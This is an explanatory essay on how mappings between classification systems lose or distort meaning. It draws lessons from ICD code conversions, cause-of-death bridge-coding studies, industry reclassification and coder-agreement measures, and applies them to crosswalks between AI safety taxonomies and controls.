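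Some mappings classed as "simple" are still difficult to use. The category includes old codes that divide neatly into several new ones. These made up 40% of the procedure codes in a set of Illinois bills from Medicaid, the public insurance programme, while only 3% were identities. One such code, for removing the appendix, maps to three new codes depending on how the surgeon reached it, so someone who has only the old code has to guess which one applies. A convoluted code, by contrast, can have one clear target, so a reader needs both the pattern and the number of targets to know what a conversion involves.

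### Rows that lose meaning

In *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018) had at least two practising physicians judge the conversion of each of 295 old codes from internal medicine bills in Illinois. Of these, 235 were convoluted codes that appeared at least ten times, and 60 were heavily used codes from the simpler patterns. The study found that 12% of the codes lost clinically important information, 18% led to overlapping categories and 13% led to something clinically different. The other 56% converted consistently.

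The table below has one example of each problem.

| Old code | New code or codes | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 413.0 Angina decubitus | I20.8 Other forms of angina pectoris | The new code no longer records that the chest pain occurs when the patient is lying down |
| 272.4 Other and unspecified hyperlipidaemia | E78.4 Other hyperlipidaemia, or E78.5 Hyperlipidaemia, unspecified | A physician has no obvious basis for choosing between the two |
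| 719.49 Pain in joint, multiple sites | M25.50 Pain in unspecified joint | Several painful joints become one |

The mappings in these rows cause different problems. In the angina row, the loss is permanent because nobody can identify these patients in the new data. In the hyperlipidaemia (raised blood fats) row, a researcher can recover all the patients by searching for both new codes, but will undercount them by searching for only one. An insurer may also pay different amounts for the two codes. The joint pain row replaces one clinical description with another, and a reader could not tell from the new code that the description had changed.

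The physicians found problems with 129 codes. Even if all 129 were among the 235 convoluted codes, the other 106 (45%) would have converted consistently. A convoluted pattern is therefore a reason to inspect a row, but weak evidence that the row is wrong.

The physicians' verdicts are uncertain. Before discussion, their agreement was only 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Caskey and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to differences in how the physicians interpreted the codes. The physicians also judged only the mappings and did not review the charts of patients whose diagnoses had been converted.

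### Direct and indirect conversion in UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a research database with health information on half a million volunteers. Its hospital records mostly use ICD codes, but its records from family doctors use Read codes, an older British system. Stroganov, Fedarovich and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes*, compared ways of converting Read codes to ICD-10. One way is to use the conversion tables that the National Health Service (NHS) and UK Biobank publish. Another, called an indirect crosswalk, is to join a table from Read codes to SNOMED CT, the medical vocabulary that has replaced them, with one from SNOMED CT to ICD-10.

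To create a set of correct answers for judging the results, the researchers drew 1,313 disease-related Read codes at random. Two curators independently matched each code to ICD-10-CM by its description, with software suggesting candidates. The team then compared the two sets of matches and agreed on a final version. The curators found a precise equivalent for only 796 codes (60.6%) and had to use a broader code for another 31.4%. Jet lag, for example, was matched to "other sleep disorders".

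Stroganov and colleagues then compared the automatic conversions with the curators' choices, and counted a conversion as precise if the first four characters of the code matched. An automatic conversion of jet lag to "other sleep disorders" would count as precise. The error rates below therefore measure how often each route missed the best available match, but not the meaning lost even in the best match.

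| Route from Read codes to ICD-10 | Share with a problem | What counts as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, using published tables | 31% | Imprecise or incorrect |
| Through SNOMED CT codes that curators chose | 48.2% | Imprecise or missing |
| Through SNOMED CT, fully automatic | 65.9% | Imprecise or missing |

The comparison is slightly biased against the indirect routes. The 31% appears to leave out 42 codes for which the published table had no entry or a wrong one, and adding them raises it to 34%. The fully automatic figure also seems to come from only 790 of the sampled codes, because SNOMED CT has no links to the older version of the Read codes. The width of the confidence interval is consistent with that number. But neither difference is large enough to explain the gap between the direct and indirect routes.

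Most failures on the fully automatic route were blanks. The joined tables gave no ICD-10 code for 43.4% of the Read codes, probably because 42% of the Read codes mapped to SNOMED CT terms that had since been retired. About 40% of the codes that did get a target got an imprecise one. If the same happens with AI crosswalks, a company that joins two of them will find many false gaps and some false coverage, especially after one of the documents has changed edition.

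The route with curated SNOMED CT codes is a better test of joining itself, because people had checked the middle step. It still did worse than the direct table. A good link from A to B, followed by the published link from B to C, often led to a different code than a person mapping directly from A to C would have chosen.

The study is also one of the few to measure how much typed relationships help. The NHS table labels its links to show whether each is an exact match, a more general target, a default, an alternative or a link that still needs checking. When Stroganov and colleagues kept only the more reliable links, the share of imprecise conversions fell from 31% to 21%, but a quarter of the codes no longer had any conversion. Using the less reliable links for only those codes raised the share to 27%. The labels helped mainly by showing which conversions to leave out or give to a person.

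One faulty link had a much larger effect than these percentages would suggest. The hospital data contained 28 patients with disorders of aromatic amino-acid metabolism, a group of rare conditions. Automatic conversion of the family doctors' records produced 21,173. The published table linked two Read codes for osteoarthritis, which is very common, to several ICD-10 codes, including one for a rare metabolic disorder. The conversion counted every target, so every patient with either osteoarthritis code was also recorded as having the rare disorder. After the team removed the wrong links, the number fell to 51.

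### How often anyone checks a map

In *Mapping Different Versions of the International Classification of Diseases*, Ahmed, Nouredanesh and colleagues reviewed 25 articles, published up to June 2024, that describe mapping one version of the ICD to another. Every article reported some quality check. In seven, the only check was that experts looked at the map. Others counted the one-to-one links or looked for sudden changes in the number of patients when the codes changed.

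Only three of the 25 articles used records that people had coded under both versions, though the review's discussion section gives the number as two. Only one article reported precision and recall, the standard measures of whether a map finds the right codes. The map's precision was 80.2%, so about a fifth of the codes it suggested were wrong. Its recall was 70.4%, so it missed about three in ten of the codes it should have found. These figures come from a single article and may not be typical.

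All 25 articles acknowledged that mapping loses information. In twelve, the researchers took no step to reduce the loss, and in twelve they left out the codes with no match or didn't report what happened to them. Ahmed and colleagues recommend that every mapping study report what share of links are one-to-many, what share of codes have no match, the rules for handling both, and any steps taken to limit the loss. Publishers of AI crosswalks could report the same information with little extra work.

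The share of one-to-one links in a map is a poor substitute for checking them. In the December 2025 release of the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) map from ICD-9-CM to SNOMED CT, 62.2% of the codes have a one-to-one link, 30.0% have several possible targets and 7.8% have none (NLM, *ICD-9-CM Diagnostic Codes to SNOMED CT Map*, 2025). When NLM first built the map, people reviewed the one-to-many links that had fewer than five targets, hoping to reduce them to one. The one-to-one links that came from an existing list of synonyms looked safest, and nobody reviewed them at that stage. NLM has since used a Canadian map to check its links and correct some of them.

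### Running the same analysis on an AI crosswalk

The network method needs only the table, so anyone could apply it to a published AI crosswalk. It would show that the crosswalk between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 maps Measure 2.7 to seven ISO targets and maps five NIST entries to the same competence clause. It would also identify entries with no counterpart.

A similar analysis of the NIST and ISO crosswalk would probably find fewer convoluted links than in the medical files, but that wouldn't show that the mapping is better. The medical files disagree with each other because their makers prepared each direction separately, and many of the convoluted links are places where they disagree. The crosswalk is a single table, so every link automatically runs both ways. To find out where the two directions would disagree, a second mapper would have to start from the ISO controls and choose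 NIST entries without seeing the existing table. Wherever the two sets of links differ, a company can't assume that evidence for one entry also works for the other.

The medical researchers could also weight their results by visits and payments. In the Illinois data, 25% of the codes that internal medicine doctors used were convoluted, and these accounted for 30% of the payments. For an AI crosswalk, the equivalent would be a count of how often companies cite each link in their compliance statements. Without that count, reviewers can't tell which bad links companies rely on most.

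Even a weighted analysis would show only where a conversion could go wrong. In the UK Biobank table, the osteoarthritis codes looked like ordinary one-to-many links, and the hospitals' own count of the rare disease revealed the error. Sudden jumps in some disease counts after October 2015 gave analysts of the US switch a similar outside check. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) discusses these jumps. The equivalent check for a link between a safety test and a control would be to assess the same AI system directly against the control and compare the result with the one from the crosswalk.

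## What happens when the same records are classified twice

In dual coding, people or software classify the same records under two systems, without using one set of codes to produce the other. Because the records are the same, any difference in the results must come from the systems or the coders. A conversion table contains only its makers' judgement about which categories correspond. Each line can look reasonable even if a third of the records in a category would be classified outside the category it is matched to.

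US health statisticians have run such comparisons, which they call bridge-coding studies, for new editions of the ICD since at least the fifth.

### The comparability ratio

A bridge study classifies the same set of records under an old system and a new one. Its main figure is the comparability ratio, which is the number of records in a category under the new system divided by the number in that category under the old one.

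*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) classified the same death certificates under both editions and counted 1,346 deaths from viral hepatitis under the ninth and 1,123 under the tenth. The ratio of the new count to the old is 0.83, so the official count would have dropped by 17% in the year of the switch even if the disease had not changed. To compare counts from before and after the switch, an analyst can multiply the old count by 0.83. Part of the drop came from an error in the coding software, and the ratio does not separate that error from the other causes.

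A category can have a ratio close to 1 even if its records have changed. Cancer as a whole has a ratio of 1.007, but it gained deaths that the ninth edition had put under pneumonia and lost others to HIV and to tumours of uncertain behaviour. Detecting such movements requires the full table of old codes against new ones, or at least the share of records on which the two systems agree. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* estimates that this share ranges from 26% to 100% across categories, based on 2,296,922 double-coded deaths.

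Mismatches that large can distort comparisons between groups as well as between years. Suppose a study compares workers exposed to a chemical with workers who weren't, and most of the exposed workers died before the switch while most of the others died after it. The difference in coding would then look like an effect of the chemical. The same thing could happen when someone compares an older AI model with a newer one whose failures were sorted under a different risk taxonomy.

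### 1.85 million deaths, coded twice

The United States began using the tenth edition for causes of death in 1999, sixteen years before hospitals adopted their version. To prepare for the break in the figures, Anderson and colleagues at the National Center for Health Statistics reclassified death certificates from 1996, which already had ninth-edition codes, under the tenth edition.

Software coded most of the death certificates. It rejected about a fifth, and people had coded only 13,703 of those by hand when the report came out. The final file held 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. The file wasn't a random sample, because the software tends to reject rare causes, maternal deaths and complications of surgery. Anderson and colleagues left out the ratios for causes that the file clearly represented poorly.

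| Cause of death | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.007 | Gains and losses nearly cancel out |
| Heart disease | 0.986 | The tenth edition ignores "cardiac arrest" if the certificate names a more specific cause |
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 1.195 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia, and it includes septic shock |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.698 | Coders more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness |
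| Alzheimer's disease | 1.554 | The category now includes "Alzheimer's-type dementia" and similar terms |

The pneumonia result is the most instructive for anyone who relies on crosswalks, because the category lost about 30% of its deaths even though its definition had hardly changed. The two editions have matching categories for influenza and pneumonia, so a table would show a clean link between them. But the tenth edition changed the rule for choosing one underlying cause when a certificate lists several. If a patient had a stroke and then pneumonia, the ninth edition would often count the death under pneumonia, while the tenth counts it under stroke.

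AI taxonomies need rules of this kind too. If a model reveals someone's password, one taxonomy's rules may put the failure under privacy and another's may put it under security, even though both taxonomies have both categories. A crosswalk that links privacy to privacy wouldn't show this difference.

Anderson and colleagues also show that ignoring the ratio can distort a trend. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, 0.6982, gives 64,144 and reduces the drop to 0.7%.

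The correction for Alzheimer's disease goes out of date. Nearly all the extra deaths came from presenile dementia, a ninth-edition category that grew from 11,877 deaths in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio was at least 1.69 by 1998 and could have reached 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. An analyst who applied the 1996 ratio to 1998 deaths would mistake part of the coding change for a real rise in the disease. Anderson and colleagues also warn against applying the national ratios to single states or age groups without care, because the mix of causes differs between them. For the same reason, a ratio measured on one AI model's failures might not hold for a model that fails in different ways.

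A single instruction to coders can change the ratio considerably. The ratio for motor vehicle accidents was at first 0.853, because the tenth edition doesn't let coders assume that a vehicle had a motor. It rose to 0.975 after US officials decided to count any vehicle accident on a road or highway as a motor vehicle accident.

Broad categories can be much more stable. *Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2* groups serious childhood conditions into ten categories, with a list of codes for each edition of the ICD. For deaths from 1996, the ratios for all ten were between 0.95 and 1.05, though one category, dependence on medical technology, contained only six deaths under each edition, so its ratio of exactly 1 means very little. Broad categories also give less detail. A category as wide as "respiratory" doesn't show which respiratory diseases had different counts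 under the two editions.

### The jumps of October 2015

When US hospitals switched to ICD-10 codes in 2015, researchers had plenty of data from before and after, but mostly from different patients. Mainor, Morden and colleagues (2018), in *ICD-10 Coding Will Challenge Researchers*, used the hospital records of everyone on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They compared how often each condition appeared on discharge records in the last quarter of 2015, the first under the new codes, with how often it appeared in the last quarter of 2014. They then subtracted the average change between the same quarters of earlier years to allow for existing trends.

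Some conditions jumped. With the General Equivalence Mappings as the converter and a standard list of conditions called the Elixhauser definitions, psychoses rose 10.9% more than the earlier trend and cardiac arrhythmias fell 8.9% below it. The jumps were smaller with Medicare's own definitions. Comparing the last quarter of 2015 directly with that of 2014, the largest were a 3.2% rise in chronic obstructive lung disease and a 1.8% fall in depression, while heart attacks stayed level. (Mainor and colleagues give some changes in percent and others in percentage points, so the direction of the jumps is more certain than their size.)

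Careful work on the definitions didn't solve the problem. A Canadian team combined an algorithm with clinical judgement to align another list of conditions across the two editions. On the Medicare data, dementia still rose by 8.5 points and chronic lung disease fell by 3.3 points under their version.

An early version of Medicare's definitions produced a 20% jump in asthma. Clinicians on the team noticed that three codes in the asthma definition fitted chronic obstructive lung disease better, and the jump disappeared when they removed those codes. They looked for similar explanations elsewhere and found none.

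A time series like this can't separate a change in coding from a real change, because both appear in the same number. The patients were different in late 2014 and late 2015, and the staff who assigned the codes in 2015 were new to the system and probably made more mistakes than they would a year later. Subtracting the earlier trend removes only changes that continue at their old pace, so a real increase in a disease that autumn would have looked like a coding effect. Mainor and colleagues say they can't establish causality. Kusnoor and colleagues similarly concluded that researchers in the wider literature had generally not established whether the jumps came from the mapping, coding errors or the codes themselves.

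The jumps also depend on whose records are studied. Kusnoor and colleagues describe a study of a million patients in the Veterans Affairs health system, which found that the rates of most of 34 chronic conditions were consistent across the switch. The exceptions included Alzheimer's disease and HIV.

Time series have one advantage over bridge studies, in which a small expert team and its software apply the new rules to old records. Time series show what happens when thousands of ordinary coders use the new system under ordinary conditions.

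An AI company may change its model and its test categories at the same time, since taxonomies such as Eticas's change between versions. If the new model had a higher failure rate under a broadened category, nobody could tell from the two rates whether the model had become worse. But if the company had kept the old model's outputs, it could reclassify them under the new category and compare the models directly. This would take much less work than recoding two million death certificates.

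### Businesses that changed industry on paper

Statistical offices have the same problem with industries. Around 2000, the United States replaced its Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) with the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). NAICS groups workplaces by how they produce things. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, SIC grouped some workplaces this way but others by different criteria, such as the type of customer they served. A business could therefore move to another sector without changing anything it did. In *The Effects of Industry Classification Changes on US Employment Composition*, Fort and Klimek (2016) examine how much such moves account for shifts in US employment between 1976 and 2009. The switch to NAICS moved many activities out of manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade.

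The Bureau's quarterly count of jobs and wages last used SIC for its 2000 figures. The Bureau told users in *Change in Industry Classification Systems* that the 2001 data are not comparable with those for earlier years. For its monthly payroll survey, it joined the old and new series by converting the old data to NAICS. It rebuilt every payroll series back to at least 1990, and some back to 1939, according to InContext's *Background on the Data*.

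How accurately an analyst can rebuild a series depends on the kind of change. The economist O’Kray-Murphy sorts the changes in the 2022 revision of NAICS into five types, which together affected about 2.56 million workplaces and 17.25 million jobs. The jobs total overstates how many jobs moved, because it includes industries that only got a new code. When the revision merged several industries, an analyst can add up the old series to get the new one exactly, but for a split industry the analyst has to assume weights to divide the old series, unless there are records with both the old and new codes.

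Dually coded records are fairly easy to find for industries. A bakery that was open before and after a switch between classification systems can have a code under each, and an analyst can apply its new code to earlier years if its business hasn't changed. For a bakery that closed before the switch, the analyst has to estimate. The further back a series goes, the more of it usually rests on estimates.

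### What a score hides

People usually feed codes into a score or a model, which may magnify or reduce errors in the codes.

Hospitals and researchers use the Charlson comorbidity index to predict whether a patient will die within a year. It adds up points for 17 conditions, such as dementia and diabetes. In *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022) calculated the index twice for the same US hospital patients, 1.1 million from 2013 and 1.6 million from 2018, once directly from their ICD codes and once using SNOMED CT codes. The team obtained the SNOMED CT codes by mapping the ICD lists and then having clinical experts correct the result.

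In the 2013 Medicaid data, the average total score was similar in both versions, at 3.75 with SNOMED CT and 3.60 with the ICD codes, and both predicted deaths about equally well. But 11% of patients (36,021) were classified as having dementia in one version and 8% (26,351) in the other, a 37% increase over the smaller group. The larger group included everyone in the smaller one, so the mapping had only added patients.

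Fortin and colleagues report no significant difference for any condition. They used a common rule that treats two groups as balanced if the gap between them is less than 0.1 standard deviations, and the gap for dementia was 0.07. That rule is reasonable for adjusting a study for general ill health, but it would be a poor guide for planning dementia care. The extra patients aren't necessarily errors. The experts judged some of the additional codes clinically relevant, and without the patients' charts one can't tell which version is more accurate.

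The gap also nearly closed in the 2018 Medicaid data, which used the newer edition of the ICD codes, where the shares were 10.0% and 9.6%. The same SNOMED CT definition agreed well with the newer edition and badly with the older one.

An overall AI safety score could hide the same thing, and a control usually concerns one category.

Performance can drop much more when a model depends on particular codes. In *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification*, Muratovic-Colic, Hübner and colleagues (2026) tested a US model for detecting a rare heart disease from patients' diagnosis codes. Their patients were in Berlin, where hospitals use the German version of the tenth edition. The mapping was fairly straightforward. Of 946 German codes, 721 matched a US code exactly, 119 matched only on the first three characters, and the researchers mapped the other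 106 by hand.

The model uses 1,872 features, but only 640 of them occurred in the German data. Six of the ten features that mattered most in the US are detailed types of heart failure that don't exist in the German version. The model treats a missing code as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition, which is the same mistake as treating a blank cell in a crosswalk as a gap.

Muratovic-Colic and colleagues measured how well the model ranked patients with the disease above patients without it, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. It scored 80% on a large US hospital dataset and 68% on the Berlin data. When the researchers limited the model to the 54 features that also appeared in a second, questionnaire-based group of German patients, it scored 47%.

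The mapping is probably responsible for part of this decline, but the study can't show how much. The German groups were small, with 76 patients who had the disease in these comparisons, and the researchers picked them from a specialist centre and a study of heart valve patients. Dual coding would settle the question, because if coders gave the same Berlin patients US codes directly from their charts, the difference between the two scores would be the effect of the mapping alone.

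### AI records with more than one label

A search of recent preprints found no study that labels the same AI prompts, outputs or incidents under two safety taxonomies and compares the labels category by category. One may exist, but it can't be well known. *SalamahBench* (2026) notes that many groups still use their own safety categories, so such a study would be useful.

The closest thing to a shared set of records is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, explain that it hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), relabels the database's incidents under MIT's own categories.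 So some incidents should already have two sets of labels, which someone could compare without labelling anything new.

Some pairs of taxonomies aren't worth comparing because they classify different things. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify why an incident happened from those that classify the harm it did. If a face recognition system leads to a wrongful arrest, the cause may be a biased dataset and the harm a loss of liberty, so the two labels are compatible. The best pair to compare in the database is probably the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's harm framework and MIT's list of seven risk domains with 24 subdomains, since both deal with harm.

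Incidents from different repositories would be harder to use. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the same incident may appear in more than one repository, but each has its own definitions of harm and incident. Someone would first have to match the entries, and the sample would contain only events that met both repositories' definitions.

Researchers have also put new labels on old test prompts. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether language models refuse harmful requests, used GPT-4 to sort prompts from ten earlier datasets into 44 new categories. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) comes closer to dual coding. It took image-generator prompts that their creators had already labelled by harm and relabelled them all under a taxonomy called AIR 2024. The reviewers checked the method against 1,316 prompts that they had labelled by hand.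 This check shows how well the method applies AIR 2024, but not how AIR 2024 differs from the earlier labels. Comparing the old labels with the new ones would show that, and the data seem to allow it.

Other projects compare or convert categories without reclassifying any records. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares an industry consortium's taxonomy with seventeen others and finds that eleven cover all of its categories or all but one. The comparison is useful, but the same method would also have matched the two editions of the ICD on pneumonia. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how language models represent dangerous content, maps the categories of earlier benchmarks to eight types of hazard. Each prompt takes the type assigned to its old category and nobody reviews it again, so if a category contains prompts of two types, the resulting errors go unnoticed.

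*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) classifies the same 6,000 prompts in two ways, though by two criteria instead of two taxonomies. It records whether each prompt is malicious and whether each of seven models responded to it safely. About 3,180 prompts (53%) are labelled malicious, but only 509 drew an unsafe response from at least one model. A gap is expected because models refuse most malicious requests, but a table that linked "malicious prompts" to "unsafe behaviour" would connect two categories whose counts differ by a factor of six.

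### The missing study

A proper bridge study for AI would start with a few thousand outputs from several models. One group of coders would sort them under the first taxonomy and another group under the second, each following its taxonomy's rules for outputs that fit two categories. Neither group would see the other's labels or any crosswalk. This invented table shows what the result might look like for 100 failures.

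| First taxonomy | Second: privacy | Second: security | Second: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Security | 10 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| Other | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

All three comparability ratios are exactly 1, but 30 of the 100 failures have changed category. A company that reported only totals would not notice the change. If it had to show an auditor its privacy failures, though, the records it selected under the first taxonomy would include ten that the second puts in other categories and omit ten that the second classifies as privacy failures.

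The researchers would need a separate table for each model to check whether the ratios hold across models. They would also need one table for failures and another for all outputs, because a failure rate depends on both. Because companies care more about controls than taxonomies, a second stage would compare the crosswalk's links with direct assessments against the controls. A ratio would be of little use at that stage, because an auditor needs to know whether a particular test supports a particular control. A ratio can correct a national count of deaths, for example, without identifying which deaths changed category.

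The hardest part would be getting coders to label consistently. The software that classifies death certificates applies the same rules in the same way every time, but people and language models don't. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people and a language model followed a single set of instructions and disagreed on 10% of 1,050 prompts and responses. Some of the 30 failures that moved in the invented table could have moved because of this kind of disagreement rather than because the taxonomies differ. At least two coders would have to label every output under each taxonomy, so that the researchers could compare how often coders disagree within a taxonomy with how often labels differ between taxonomies.

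## How far people and language models agree on a mapping

A disagreement rate of 10% can be good or bad, depending on how often the coders would have agreed by chance. Two people who label nearly every AI output "harmless" will agree nearly all the time, even if they never pick the same harmful one. The problem is worse for mappings because most pairs of entries in two frameworks are unrelated. Two mappers will leave mostly the same pairs unmatched, however much they disagree about which pairs to match.

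### Why 98% agreement can be poor

Suppose two coders each read 1,000 AI outputs and mark 10 as privacy failures, but only 2 outputs are on both lists.

| | Second coder: failure | Second coder: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: failure | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| First coder: no failure | 8 | 982 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The coders agree on 984 outputs, or 98.4%. But if each had picked 10 outputs at random, they would have agreed on 98.02% on average (0.01 × 0.01 for both marking an output, plus 0.99 × 0.99 for neither marking it). Cohen's kappa, which Caskey and colleagues used for their physicians, compares the two figures:

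κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.984 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or 0.19. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha instead uses disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The coders disagree on 1.6% of outputs and chance would produce about 1.98%, so alpha is also 0.19. Researchers tend to use alpha when they have more than two coders, when some coders skipped some items, or when some disagreements are worse than others, as on a scale from 0 to 10.

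The same thing happens with real data. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, two people independently labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents, using 32 types of response. For the type "conflict of interest protections", they agreed on 291 records (97%), but kappa was only 0.17. One person used the label three times and the other eight times, and they both applied it to only one record. If the first person's other two labels had also matched the second person's, kappa would have been 0.54. For categories this rare, it helps to see the counts as well as kappa.

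A rare category can still have a high kappa. The same two people gave the label "environmental impact management" to exactly the same 10 records, so its kappa was 1.

Researchers also use different standards for what counts as good agreement. The two people's kappa across all 32 types was 0.76, which the paper calls "substantial" on a widely used scale. Krippendorff is stricter, recommending firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. Even a kappa of 1 shows only that coders are consistent, since two people who misread a category in the same way will agree perfectly.

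### Four methods, then two researchers

*Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) links 203 techniques that attackers use to 73 tasks that protect a software supply chain, meaning the outside code and tools that go into a company's software. The techniques come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and the tasks come from P-SSCRM, which merges ten frameworks. A link means that the task helps to counter the technique. Like a link from an AI safety test to a control, it joins two different kinds of thing, though the mapping isn't about AI.

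The team looked for links in four ways:

- Joining published tables. One table links the technique "unsecured credentials" to a NIST security control, another links that control to a NIST software development task, and a third links that task to "automated security scanning tools" in P-SSCRM. The team found 125 possible chains of frameworks, but only 17 had data all the way through.
- Asking a language model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, took one pair at a time and answered whether the task countered the technique.
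- Using ATT&CK's own mitigations. ATT&CK already links its techniques to general defences, so one author matched those defences to P-SSCRM tasks and another reviewed the matches.
- Reading about real attacks. The team went through 106 reports on SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils, three well-known supply-chain incidents, and recorded which tasks had countered a technique or would have helped.

Together the four strategies produced 4,458 unique candidate links, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.1. The published totals imply that at least three quarters of these links each came from only one strategy. Raw agreement was much higher, with any two strategies agreeing on average on roughly 84% of the 14,819 possible pairs of a technique and a task, but that figure counts the roughly 10,400 pairs that no strategy linked.

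Hamer and colleagues kept the 251 links that at least three strategies had found. These covered 94 of the 203 techniques and 42 of the 73 tasks.

In August 2026 the team extended the mapping by hand to 42 techniques that the attackers in the reports had used but that still had no link. Checking all 4,207 remaining candidates would have taken too long, so they checked only the 437 that came from the attack reports and at least one other strategy. Two researchers judged these independently, using the same descriptions of the techniques and the same objectives and assessment questions for the tasks. They disagreed on 26, which gives a kappa of 0.85. After a third author helped settle the disagreements, the team added 79 links, which brought the coverage to 136 techniques and 43 tasks.

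An alpha of 0.1 and a kappa of 0.85 can both be true because the alpha measures agreement among four methods that used different evidence. The attack reports, for example, could hardly produce links for techniques that those attackers never used, whereas the language model could give an answer for any pair. The kappa measures agreement between two people who followed the same instructions and read the same material about a short list of candidates, so it is not surprising that they agreed more often.

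The higher figure doesn't show that the 79 links are right. If both researchers read a task's description too broadly, they would have accepted the same wrong links. The figure also doesn't cover the 3,770 candidates that the filter removed before anyone judged them.

The second round also casts some doubt on the first. The team rejected 358 of the 437 candidates (82%), even though manual reading of attack reports and at least one other strategy had found each one. Hamer and colleagues don't report reviewing the original 251 links in the same way. A link that three strategies found is probably more reliable than one that two found, but I expect a similar review would remove some of the 251 too.

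Hamer and colleagues argue that the low alpha shows the methods can't substitute for one another, so mappers should combine them and look for links that several methods find. This makes sense if each method misses different links, but alpha would also be low if one method were mostly guessing. Requiring three methods to agree protects against guesses but loses correct links that only one or two methods could find. The methods may also be less independent than they seem, since the language model had probably seen some of the published tables in its training data.

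After the update, 67 techniques still have no link, and some of these blanks are probably false gaps.

### What coders of AI incidents confuse

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children. They coded each incident for the harm to the child, the harm to the wider population and the main failure behind it. On a random sample of 150 incidents, two coders reached an alpha of 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat any finding that depends on the failure categories as provisional. Kappa was 0.58 for judging whether an incident plausibly involved a worst-case harm that the reports couldn't confirm.

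One of their examples shows why failures are hard to code. A school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They coded the main failure as poor reliability, but they also note that nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded. Another coder could reasonably have chosen the missing check as the main failure. A crosswalk would then link the incident to a control on human oversight instead of one on accuracy.

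*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson (2026), describes how three language models sorted 6,639 security incidents into 20 categories. These were the candidates for the 2026 edition of a ranked list of risks for applications built on language models, published by OWASP, a software security organisation. Human reviewers checked part of the result. Precision, the share of incidents placed in a category that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a system's instructions. It was only 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which store text as numbers so that a model can search it. If a crosswalk linked the vector database category to a control, about seven in eight of the incidents behind the link would be irrelevant.

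The table below lists the categories that the two studies found hardest to separate.

| Categories | Study | Reason for the confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Improper use and malicious use | Jiao and colleagues | The boundary is contested, probably because it depends on what the user intended |
| Violating the norms of a setting and failing to comply with governance rules | Jiao and colleagues | The boundary is contested, and one act can do both |
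| Exposing a system's hidden instructions and prompt injection | Lambros and Wilson | Attackers often expose the instructions in order to write a better injection |
| Vector database weaknesses and data poisoning | Lambros and Wilson | The two are close in concept but separate in the taxonomy |
| Misinformation, weaponised AI, and getting past safeguards with images, video or audio | Lambros and Wilson | A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation is all three |

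Some of these confusions matter much more for a crosswalk than for research. Jiao and colleagues' main finding is that harm to children occurs more often alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment than alongside defects in the model. Confusing improper with malicious use hardly affects that finding, because both are misuse. But the two would lead to different controls, since a company might respond to improper use with clearer instructions and to malicious use with account bans.

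A better classifier wouldn't resolve the overlap between categories, the last problem in the table. Lambros and Wilson attribute the overlap to the categories themselves and note that their human reviewers also found it hard to resolve. The usual remedy is to let an incident have several labels, but coders then have to agree on the whole set. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, where a record could have up to five labels, the two human coders chose identical sets for only 81 of the 300 records.

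Those two people agreed most on public events, such as court and police action (kappa 0.91) and removal from the market (0.92). They agreed much less on assessments of societal impact (0.55), access for third parties (0.57) and frameworks for safety decisions (0.58). This is a problem for mapping because many controls in AI management standards resemble the second group.

Clearer rules can help, but they are hard to write. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* has rules for borderline cases, which the two people and the language model did not receive. The rules put a regulator's fine under legal action and reserve the financial category for compensation and settlements. But one of the paper's worked examples gives a regulator's fine both labels.

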